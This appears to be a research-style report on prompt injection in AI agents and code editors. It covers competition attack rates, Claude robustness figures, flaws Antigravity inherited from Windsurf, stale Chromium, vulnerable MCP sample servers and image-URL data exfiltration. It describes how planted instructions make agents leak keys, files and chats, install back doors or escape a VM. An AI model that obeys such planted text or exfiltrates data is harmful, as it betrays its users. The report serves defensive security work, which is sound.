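These results are old, and none of the eight models in the browser study is current. Developers have since begun to test agents directly. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports refusal rates comparable to those of other recent Claude models. Crude jailbreaks are also much less effective than they were. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested 7,826 harmful goals on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

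### From one model to another

An attack that works on one model often works on others. The best evidence is a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records clerk. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly once in 29 tries, and every model failed repeatedly.

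Attackers who addressed the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted instructions in content that the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and planted instructions in 36.8%. Two common strategies were to write text disguised as new system instructions and to imitate the model's own reasoning. Both exploit the confusion about roles that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell later measured inside a model.

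The researchers tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same maker, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, shared weaknesses. A product that moves to the next model in the same family may therefore keep some of the old model's weaknesses, even though all the weights have changed.

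Attacks also transferred between jobs. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, worked for 58% of the 44 jobs on Gemini 1.5 Flash and for 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from a different company. The organisers then assembled 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per job, the models failed in 20–60% of the jobs. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models failed in nearly all the jobs. These rates are much higher than a newcomer's first attempts would achieve because the attacks had already worked, although real attackers can also reuse successful attacks.

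Gray Swan has since run a contest on indirect injection, in which attackers also had to hide the attack from the user. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model.

### Success rates of current models

Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, at least on the tests that model makers publish. Most of the detailed figures are for Anthropic's models because Anthropic publishes the most detail, so they aren't evidence that Claude is unusually weak. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of up to 92% for competing models on a test where Opus 4.5 reached 63%. The technology news site VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card and later did the same for Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based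 prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
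| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 7.03% | not given | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | not given | 5.5% after 15 | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | not given | 2.0% after 15 | The Decoder |

For Opus 5 as a browser agent, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

The table shows how much a model's failure rate depends on its environment and safeguards, but the tests differ too much for it to work as a ranking. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding environment but failed most of the time in the graphical one. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced its failure rate in the graphical environment from 78.6% to 57.1%, and Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. A developer who builds on one of these models needs the figure for a product like their own, with the safeguards that product will have.

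Anthropic's newer system cards suggest continued but uneven progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of two earlier models. Resistance to indirect injection improved again in Mythos 5.1.

### A hundred attempts and a million exposures

If each attempt on Opus 4.7 had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic reported 5–6%, even though the attacker adapted to the model's responses, which should have made later attempts more likely to succeed than the first and raised the figure above 9.5%.

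Rounding may be the whole explanation. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and over 100 independent attempts it gives 5.4%.

It is also possible that the failures cluster, with a few scenarios open to attack and the rest almost closed. The Opus 4.5 results show this more clearly. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would succeed in 38% of test cases within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported figures are 33.6% and 63%, and rounding can't explain so large a difference. More than a third of the test cases withstood 100 attempts, while others must have failed quickly.

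The same may be true of Opus 4.7 on a smaller scale. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, says the Agent Red Teaming test used 19 scenarios. Suppose Opus 4.7 also faced 19, and only two were open to attack. An average success rate of 0.1% per attempt would then mean 0.95% in each of those two. After 100 attempts, the attacker would have a 62% chance of success in each, and the average over all 19 would be 6.5%. With only one weak scenario, the attacker would have an 85% chance in that scenario, and the average would be 4.5%. The reported 5–6% lies between these two averages. If this is what happened, the average misstates the risk for almost every product. Most would be nearly safe from these attacks, but a persistent attacker would probably succeed against a product that resembled a weak scenario.

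Small success rates also add up. At 0.1%, a million attacks would produce about 1,000 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The rate applies only to content that contains an attack as good as those in the test, and most web pages contain none. If one page in 10,000 did, an agent that read a million pages would encounter 100 attacks, and the expected number of successes would be 0.1. But an attacker can send a million emails at very little cost, and every one can contain an attack.

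Because so many products share a model, successful attacks may come in bursts. Attackers might fail for months and then find wording that works against a large share of the agents running on that model, until its maker or the individual developers respond. A burst like this would be much harder to contain than a steady series of successes, even if the average success rate were the same.

### Will better models remove the problem?

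A model can improve by becoming more capable or by being better trained to resist attacks. Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to attack. The invisible-text attack became more reliable as Gemini improved, because the model got better at reading unusual encodings. In the 2025 competition, capability was only weakly related to robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded, and the much larger GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o.

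The case for resistance training is much stronger. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell by nearly two thirds. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the rate drops to "~0" for Opus 5 when Anthropic combines the model's own resistance with probes that detect injections and the automatic approval system in Claude Code. That result is impressive, but it comes from all three defenses together. Another company that builds on Opus 5 gets only the model's resistance and has to supply the other two itself.

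The browser result, with no failures in 129 scenarios, is the best evidence that a whole class of attack might disappear. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample, and real attackers will look for whatever the test left out, so the true rate could be higher.

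Tests by other organisations can produce very different results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI safety services and has a commercial reason to find failures, just as Anthropic has one to report progress. The scenarios, safeguards and definition of failure vary between such tests, so the results need not contradict each other. Finding out which of these differences matters most requires experiments that change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes this approach, based on work with 14 models.

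Better training has removed most of the easy attacks and may be close to removing some kinds entirely, but it is far from solving the problem for products that handle text from strangers at scale. Keeping the chance of any success in a million independent attacks below 1% would require a success rate under one in 100 million per attack. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million attempted attacks with no successes, and attackers would have to stop inventing new methods in the meantime.

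## Which weaknesses come with reused code and host software?

Antigravity's vulnerability to invisible text came from the Gemini model, but several of its other early flaws came from Windsurf, an older code editor with a built-in agent called Cascade. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code and released Antigravity on 18 November 2025. Windsurf was a fork of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), so Antigravity contained code and design choices from at least two earlier editors.

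### From Windsurf to Antigravity

Johann Rehberger reported a set of flaws to Windsurf on 30 May 2025, nearly six months before Antigravity came out. According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, the company confirmed receipt within a few days and then stopped answering his questions. It had also lost its chief executive and members of its core team. Rehberger published in August but withheld the text of his data-theft attacks because the flaws were still open. Windsurf told him only after he published that it was working on fixes, and it gave no date. The security firm HiddenLayer (2025) also reported a data leak to Windsurf on 1 August, heard nothing, and published on 17 October.

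When Google released Antigravity, Rehberger checked whether the Windsurf flaws still worked. A week after the launch he described five issues.

| Issue | What went wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terminal commands | By default, the agent decided which commands were safe to run | Rehberger does not trace it to Windsurf |
| 2. Hidden instructions | The agent obeyed text that the user could not see | Gemini |
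| 3. MCP tools | Connected tools ran without the user's approval | Probably Windsurf, which had the same gap |
| 4. Web-reading tool | The agent could send private data out while requesting a page | Windsurf |
| 5. Displayed images | The editor could send private data out while loading a picture | Windsurf |

The web-reading tool is the clearest case of inheritance. An agent fetches a page by sending the page's address to the server that hosts it. A hijacked agent can add the contents of a private file to an address on the attacker's server, which then records the data, even though the tool was only meant for reading. Rehberger used this method to take secrets from a developer's configuration file, first in Windsurf and then in Antigravity. The tool had the same name in both editors, and neither asked the user before making the request. HiddenLayer found that a similar leak worked in Windsurf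 even with automatic execution turned off.

Embrace The Red describes issues 4 and 5 as inherited from Windsurf. Magid and Kupchik (2026), in *The Space Race*, later found signs of the shared code in the separate process that handles Antigravity's exchanges with the model. The process had the same kind of infrastructure as Windsurf's, and many of its internal names still referred to Cascade.

The evidence for issue 3 is less direct. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* describes how a comment in a source file made Windsurf's agent copy a message from a private Slack channel into another channel without the user's confirmation. Windsurf had no setting to require confirmation, and its only relevant control was a switch for disabling individual tools. Antigravity launched with the same switch and also lacked a confirmation setting. It appears to have inherited this design from Windsurf,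 though its developers could have made the same choice independently.

Issue 2 may have come partly from Windsurf too. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that Windsurf also passed invisible text to its models, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7, running in Windsurf, followed the instructions in that text.

Rehberger did not know why Google had released a product with these flaws, but guessed that the launch had surprised its security team. He also thought most of the flaws would be relatively simple to fix. His Windsurf findings had been public since August, so anyone at Google who searched for known flaws in the licensed product could have found them. Google's engineers may have known about the flaws and decided to launch anyway, rather than failed to look for them.

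### Google's list of known issues

After researchers began reporting flaws in Antigravity, Google published a page listing two known issues. Instructions in untrusted content could make the agent leak data, and they could also make it run commands if the user had allowed it to run them automatically. Google does not pay rewards for reports of known issues, but Willison (2025) noted that the company said it was working on fixes.

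With a list like this, users learn about a risk before a fix is ready, and researchers don't spend days on something the vendor already understands. But if an entry is too broad, the vendor can file a different flaw under it, as happened to the security firm Mindgard.

Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a flaw that the firm reported on 19 November, a day after Antigravity's launch. A project folder in Antigravity can include a file of rules for the agent. Mindgard wrote rules that made the agent change a settings file outside the project, one that Antigravity reads each time it starts. The user only had to send the agent a message, even just "hi". The attacker's code then ran every time Antigravity started, even with no project open and even after the user removed and reinstalled the program. The attack worked with automatic commands turned off and with the setting meant to keep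 the agent out of other folders turned on.

Google closed the report after 48 hours, classing the behaviour as known and intended. On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data leaks. The earlier version covered only leaks through Markdown, a simple format for styled text, and the new one added tool calls and "other means". Neither version described a permanent back door. The entry on commands did not cover the attack either, because it asked researchers to report attacks that worked with automatic execution off, as this one did. Late that day, after Mindgard had published, Google used the reopened report to tell the firm that it had filed a bug with the product team.

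Mindgard argues that its attack isn't prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey a project's rules. This is debatable, since a stranger wrote the rules and the agent followed them as though they expressed the user's wishes, which is close to the usual definition of prompt injection. Mindgard's argument about the consequences is much stronger. A user who had read both of Google's entries would have expected a leaked file or an unwanted command, and could reasonably have believed that turning off automatic commands prevented the unwanted command.

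Google has since repaired other Antigravity flaws and added controls. Magid and Kupchik had found that Antigravity on Macs exposed a page containing the user's login token to other devices on the network, and Google fixed this in January 2026. It paid them a reward for that report but dismissed a related method of stealing the token because the attacker would already need access to the computer. In April, researchers at Pillar Security disclosed a way to run code despite "secure mode", Antigravity's strictest setting. CyberScoop reports that Google had patched the flaw.

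Some of the new controls relate to issues on Rehberger's list. DeepakNess describes a sandbox for terminal commands in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*. Google offered it first on Macs and left it off by default. It would limit the damage from issue 1 for people who turn it on. NewReleases' *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9* records added protection for the folder that holds a project's version history. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a permissions picker in October and, in November, an approval request before the browser agent downloads a file. None of these announcements mentions the web-reading tool, the image leak or approval for MCP tools. Google may have fixed all three without announcing it, or the permissions picker may cover some of them.

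### A trust prompt that users cannot refuse

The Mindgard attack also got past a safeguard that Antigravity inherited from VS Code. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code prompts them to choose whether to trust its authors. Users who decline can still read and edit files in a restricted editor. Antigravity shows the same prompt, but if the user declines, the agent never loads and the chat panel displays a loading message indefinitely. Because people install Antigravity for the agent, nearly everyone has to accept.

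The prompt's wording made the problem worse. It warned that the agent might leak or lose data, but not that a project could install code that would run at every later launch.

Windsurf's developers had relied on the same trust prompt. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) reports that an attacker could give the agent instructions through a file's name alone, because Windsurf added file names to the user's request. Its developers considered the trust prompt a partial mitigation. The prompt helps a user who has doubts about a stranger's project they have just downloaded, but it does little for someone who trusted a project months ago and has now received a new file from a contributor.

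Google copied a sound protection, but it lost most of its value because the new product gave users a strong reason to click through it. Inherited weaknesses are usually faults in the copied code itself.

### An outdated browser inside the editor

Windsurf and its competitor Cursor, another fork of VS Code, also contained old code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Microsoft built VS Code with Electron, which packages Chromium so that programmers can build desktop applications with web technology. When Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, the fix has to pass through Electron and VS Code before the makers of a fork can merge it.

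The security company OX Security investigated why the two editors lacked a particular Chromium fix. Both were built on VS Code 1.99.3 when the current version was 1.103.2. Their copy of Chromium was six major releases behind, while VS Code kept its own copy up to date. OX Security found at least 80 known flaws in the old copy, five of which attackers had already exploited in real attacks. The two vendors could not easily update Chromium alone because the version they could use depended on their version of VS Code.

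By October 2025 the count had risen to at least 94. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* dates the editors' last Chromium update to 21 March. To show that the delay mattered, the company exploited CVE-2025-7656, a flaw in the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. Clicking a link made Cursor's agent open a web page in the editor's built-in browser, and the page caused a crash. The attack also worked on the latest Windsurf and on old versions of VS Code, but failed on the current VS Code. This is good evidence that the outdated Chromium was to blame, rather than something Cursor or Windsurf had added.

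OX Security contacted both companies on 12 October. Windsurf didn't reply. Cursor answered, "We consider self-DOS to be out of scope", meaning that it did not treat a user crashing their own program as a security problem. "Self" is a poor description because the page came from someone else, but the position is understandable if a crash is all that can happen, since the user can restart the editor. OX Security also argues that the flaw corrupts memory in a way that could let an attacker run code. Flaws of this kind often allow that, but OX Security demonstrated only the crash.

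OX Security calls all 94 flaws exploitable, although its earlier analysis acknowledged that a browser vulnerability might not apply to a desktop application. Some of the 94 probably involve functions that a code editor never uses. The company demonstrated one working crash, and somebody would have to check the other 93 or more flaws. Replacing the old browser code is likely to be less work for a vendor than proving that each flaw is harmless, and the vendor will have to replace it eventually anyway.

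The two editors had 1.8 million users between them, many of whom had access to their employers' source code and production systems. OX Security told those users that they could not fix the problem themselves, because only the vendor can replace the component. OX Security's count applies only to the versions of October 2025. Editors in this family generally list their Chromium version in the "About" window, so a company can at least check how old its copy is.

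Old system software beneath an agent's sandbox can cause the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI got Cowork out of its local virtual machine by combining the virtual machine's broad access to the Mac's files with a Linux kernel flaw. The kernel's developers had fixed that flaw in mid-June, according to SC Media UK. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" without a direct fix, though the next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default.

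### Ordinary editor features in an agent's hands

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months in AI code editors and add-ons, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Of these vulnerabilities, 24 had received CVE identifiers. Marzouk grouped the flaws under the name IDEsaster, after IDE, or integrated development environment, a full-featured code editor. Updating every component would not have removed them. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack methods worked on every AI editor he tested.

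The attacks share a structure. Hidden instructions hijack the agent, which then takes an action that the product allows without asking the user. That action triggers a normal feature of the editor, which causes the damage.

One such feature checks the structure of data files. A file can include the web address of its schema (a description of what the file should contain), and the editor downloads the schema automatically. A hijacked agent can exploit this by writing a file whose schema address includes stolen data, which the editor sends out when it requests the schema. A rule that makes the agent ask before visiting a website doesn't prevent this, because the agent never uses a web tool.

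Some editor settings name a program for the editor to start, for example to check code for errors. An agent with permission to edit a project's settings can therefore use them to run programs. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) describes this problem in Antigravity, where the agent could change a trusted project's settings without asking the user. VS Code's own agent asks the user before making such changes.

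Marzouk attributes this to vendors leaving the base editor out of their threat models, which set out what an attacker might do and which parts of a product need protection. In his view, the vendors considered the agent and its tools but treated the editor's existing features as safe because those features had been there for years. They had been fairly safe while a person operated them. A programmer has no reason to leak their own passwords through a schema address, so nobody designed the schema feature to prevent it.

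Marzouk inferred the vendors' reasoning from their products, since outsiders rarely see a threat model. Still, the breadth of his results supports him. Zed's developers wrote their editor from scratch, and Junie works in JetBrains editors, which have their own code base, so one bad component in VS Code is unlikely to explain all the results. These teams seem to have shared an assumption rather than a bug. The findings also received more than one CVE identifier, which fits this reading because a flaw in shared code should have only one.

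The prompt in VS Code suggests that Microsoft has considered what an agent could do with the settings. This is weak evidence against Marzouk, because GitHub Copilot, also a Microsoft product, was on his list, and Microsoft may have added the prompt after someone reported the problem. The prompt does show that a fix can be small, since Microsoft kept the feature and only required a person to approve an agent's changes to the files that control it. The drawback is that users get one more approval request, when they already approve most of the ones they see.

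Who should make the repair is less clear. In a fork or an add-on, one company may have made the editor, including its schema feature, and another may have added the agent. The editor's maker can fairly say that its feature works as documented, but the company that adds the agent is usually the only one that knows which features the agent can now reach.

### Sample code that thousands copied

Developers also inherit flaws from code published only as an example. Anthropic, which created MCP, released reference servers, small programs that show how to connect a model to a particular kind of tool or data. One of them, for the widely used SQLite database, inserted user input directly into its database commands, which left it open to SQL injection.

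*Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that people had forked or copied a vulnerable MCP server more than 5,000 times. Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, so the code stayed public but nobody maintained it. Trend Micro told Anthropic about the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was out of scope, and it planned no patch.

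Trend Micro describes a hypothetical company whose support agent reads customer tickets from the database. New tickets are marked "pending" while a filter checks them for malicious instructions, and the agent handles only tickets marked "open". An attacker submits a ticket through the web form and uses the SQL flaw to create a second ticket already marked "open". The agent, which has access to email, follows the second ticket's instructions to send customer records to the attacker.

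The attacker could have put the same instructions in an ordinary ticket, but the old flaw lets them get around the filter. It also makes the text look like a record the company has already checked, and designers often let agents treat internal records as safe.

Anthropic had a reasonable case, because it had clearly labelled the server as a reference implementation not for production use, and a company that has to maintain every example it publishes will publish fewer of them. But people learn from reference code by copying it, and their copies don't necessarily include the label from the original repository. Anthropic could still have made a last correction to the archived project or put a warning at the top of its page. Either would have taken little work and reached people who copied the code later, though not those who already had it.

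The number of products that were at risk is uncertain. Trend Micro says the flaw exists in thousands of agents, many of them likely in production, but it bases this on the number of copies, and programmers often fork a project just to read it or try it briefly. Some also fix the code they copy. The maintainer of one fork, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* (2025), added tests for SQL injection because of the vulnerability "reported in the news", and released a safer way of building queries in September 2025. However, news coverage is an unreliable way to tell thousands of people that they need to change their code.

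A similar flaw in another reference server better shows how flawed code stays in use. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that an attacker could get around a restriction in Anthropic's server for Postgres, a larger database system, that was supposed to let agents read data but not change it. Anthropic had retired the server on 10 July 2025, but in late August the package was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week, even though a corrected fork was available. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the figure isn't a count of new users, but it does show that a good deal of software was still installing the flawed package after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

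Anthropic still maintained its reference server for Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, when the security start-up Cyata found flaws in it. The flaws could give an attacker access to files and in some cases let them run programs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that they affected default installations released before 18 December 2025. Users could therefore protect themselves by updating, unlike users of the archived SQLite server.

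Some SQL injection flaws in MCP servers have origins other than Anthropic's SQLite example. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable, and SQL injection was among the most common types in this group. Some of the affected servers may descend from the SQLite example. Others probably contain the same mistake because a programmer made it independently or a coding model learned it from older code. The researchers saw signs of AI involvement in at least 20% of the repositories. A flaw's origin does not change the danger to the people running a server, but it determines whether fixing one original piece of code could have helped them.

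### What a defender would have to look for

The vendors in these cases tended to judge the reported part by itself. Cursor described a crash and Anthropic described a retired demonstration, both accurately. But the crash was in an editor that held company secrets and had an agent that would open a stranger's page, and other people had built products on the demonstration. A flaw's importance depended on the systems around the part, which the person assessing the report was often not responsible for.

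Different flaws have to be found in quite different ways. Old copies of Chromium or the Linux kernel are the easiest to find, because a program can compare their version numbers with a public list of vulnerabilities. That would not have worked for the leaks Antigravity inherited from Windsurf. When Google released Antigravity, there was no known corrected version to compare it with, though a researcher had warned about the leaks in blog posts. Someone had to read what outsiders had written about Windsurf and repeat their tests on Antigravity.

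Copied sample code is even harder to find. A developer may have renamed and edited the files and forgotten where they came from, so a search has to look for the faulty code pattern itself. Trend Micro gives instructions for doing this, but they only help developers who know they have a copy.

Most of the IDEsaster flaws involved editor features that worked as their designers intended, so a search for faulty code would not find these flaws. Marzouk found them by going through what an editor does automatically and asking what would happen if an attacker could write the files that trigger those actions. This kind of review takes people who know the old software well, and a company that has licensed or forked an editor may not employ anyone who wrote it.

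The evidence of harm is also uneven. Rehberger and HiddenLayer extracted secrets from working products, and Mindgard installed a persistent back door. OX Security caused a crash, and Trend Micro described an attack on a hypothetical help desk. All of these were demonstrations by researchers. The only real attacks they cite exploited Chromium flaws, and OX Security gives no example of an attacker using those flaws against a code editor.

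## Why does the same flaw do more harm in a more capable agent?

To attack an agent through hidden instructions, someone needs an entry, where their text can reach the model, and an asset, which is anything valuable the agent can access. To steal the asset, they also need an exit, through which the agent can send it out. They don't need an exit if they only want to cause damage, such as by having the agent delete files. An inherited flaw usually provides only one of these elements. The product around it provides the others, and a more capable agent has more entries, assets and exits.

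The combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally is usually called the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), who defined it this way in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three. His definition concerns theft, so it leaves out attacks that only destroy or alter things.

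A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose the private material. He also noted that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the leaks researchers found in their products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Vendors can't do that for tools that a user has combined through MCP, even if each tool is acceptable by itself.

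### Counting the paths

The number of possible leak paths is at most the number of entries times the number of assets times the number of exits. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chat product has two entries (pasted text and uploaded files), two assets (the conversation and those files) and one exit (images that the interface loads from outside addresses). It has at most 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths. An agent built on the same model might also read web pages, emails, calendar invitations and code repositories, giving it six entries. With eight assets and five exits, it would have up to 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 paths.

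A new connector can add more paths than its size suggests, especially if it serves as entry, asset and exit at once.

| Addition to the agent | Entries × assets × exits | Most paths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 × 8 × 5 | 240 | 0 |
| Private archive (asset only) | 6 × 9 × 5 | 270 | 30 |
| Public news feed (entry only) | 7 × 8 × 5 | 280 | 40 |
| Tool for publishing posts (exit only) | 6 × 8 × 6 | 288 | 48 |
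| Team messaging service (all three) | 7 × 9 × 6 | 378 | 138 |

Adding the messaging service to the chat product would give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths, an increase of only 14. A security review that looks only at the connector would miss this difference. The same arithmetic applies to an old flaw. The picture-loading exit is part of 4 paths in the chat product, but if the agent inherits it unchanged, it is part of 48 paths in the agent (six entries times eight assets).

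Permissions remove many of these paths. A read-only calendar connection can't send invitations, and a company may not give the agent access to its payroll files. Also, one path might lead to a shopping list and another to a bank password, so 240 paths are not necessarily sixty times as dangerous as 4.

The count of leak paths is more useful for deciding what to cut, because removing every entry, every asset or every exit brings it to zero. But an agent that can't read strangers' text is of little use for email or the web, and one without private data can't do much personal work. Willison therefore argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that exits are by far the easiest of the three to restrict.

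### One leak, from chat history to whole files

Since 2023, researchers have found one product after another that can leak data by loading pictures. Many chat interfaces load a picture from whatever web address the model writes, so a hijacked model can put private data in an address on the attacker's server, as it can with the web-reading tool in Windsurf and Antigravity. The user often doesn't have to click anything.

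Roman Samoilenko demonstrated an early version of this attack against ChatGPT in April 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes how a malicious website added instructions to any text a visitor copied, in the hope that the visitor would paste it into ChatGPT. The attack aimed to steal the conversation through a single-pixel image.

Johann Rehberger reported the same kind of leak to Microsoft that month, and Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* dates the fix to 15 June. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes the same flaw in Claude. Rehberger uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein containing hidden instructions, which made Claude send out a 20-word summary of the user's earlier messages. Within two weeks, Anthropic changed the interface so that pictures loaded only after the user clicked. In these early products,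 the attacker mostly got what the user had typed or uploaded.

OpenAI was slower, and began to address the leak only in December 2023, eight months after the first report. ChatGPT's web version then started checking each picture's address before loading it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the iPhone app still lacked the check. Even on the web, Rehberger could leak some text one character at a time, because the check approved addresses for nine of the 36 letters and digits he tried. He observed that the risk had grown "with each new feature release", including plugins and web browsing.

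ChatGPT later gained a memory and could draw on past chats. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reported that this information was in the model's prompt, where hidden instructions could reach it. Some of the bypasses Rehberger had reported in October 2024 for OpenAI's address check still worked. An attacker who hijacked one conversation could now learn about earlier ones.

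In code editors, the same flaw could leak passwords and keys. Cursor can draw diagrams from text descriptions, and these could include images from outside addresses. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how a comment in a source file made the agent find an API key in the project and send it out when the diagram appeared. A second demonstration stole the agent's stored memories of the developer. A stolen key can be worse than a stolen conversation because the thief can use it to get into another system. Cursor resolved the report within a week and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), a vulnerability record from that October, describes the same kind of leak in version 1.6 and earlier, so the first fix was either incomplete or didn't last.

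GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, could leak secrets and source code from private repositories. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GitHub already restricted where images could come from, but the attack bypassed this restriction through GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub then turned off images in Copilot Chat completely.

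Other vendors found, as Anthropic did with its Files API, that data could leak through an approved address. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes two examples. One of the web domains approved in Salesforce's Agentforce had an expired registration, so researchers registered it and received customers' details. The email program Superhuman allowed images from the Google address that hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could use a form to collect the contents of dozens of emails.

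Microsoft 365 Copilot had a more complicated version, SearchLeak, which researchers at Varonis disclosed in June 2026. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that Copilot made its answers safe to display only after it finished writing them, so a picture could load first. Bing's image search, an approved Microsoft service, would fetch any address it received and so relay the data. The attack needed one click from the victim. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) lists emails, meeting details and one-time login codes among the data at risk.

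### A short link to a large file

Copilot Cowork, a separate Microsoft agent, works with a user's email, Teams messages and files. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the agent could leak much more by the same route. The testers uploaded a skill with hidden instructions and asked the agent to review the week's work. The agent obtained download links for the user's recent files and sent the user a Teams message containing pictures with those links in their addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the pictures and the attacker received the links. Anyone with a link could download the file without logging in.

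An image URL can hold only a limited amount of text, so stealing a long document this way would ordinarily be slow. Microsoft's agent made the old leak worse, even though the URL could hold no more text than before, because the agent could create download links, which are short and give access to the entire file.

The more capable model leaked more. The agent's automatic setting chose between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When the testers selected Opus 4.7 themselves, it searched more thoroughly, as a user would normally want for a weekly review, and also exposed every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

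The attack worked in all five trials, which puts its true success rate above about 55% at 95% confidence. Anthropic reported a far lower rate for Opus 4.7, 0.1% per attempt. The difference is probably because the attack's instructions were in a skill, which the agent is supposed to follow. They took up five of the skill's 81 lines.

Giving models the power to act and access to email, a calendar and a memory mostly increased how much attackers could take by exploiting their mistakes. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that a model's mistakes go from embarrassing to exploitable once it has these capabilities, but attackers could already exploit ChatGPT's mistakes in April 2023, when it had little of this.

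### How much does human approval help?

A person who checks the agent's actions could stop an attack before the last step, but nobody had that chance in the Copilot Cowork case. Microsoft's documentation said the agent would ask before sending an email or a Teams message, yet it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. A picture in such a message could still send data to a stranger, though the exemption is understandable because a note to oneself looks harmless. The agent's activity log also didn't show the contents of the message. PromptArmor points out that a weekly review is a natural job to schedule, so the attack could repeat every week with nobody watching.

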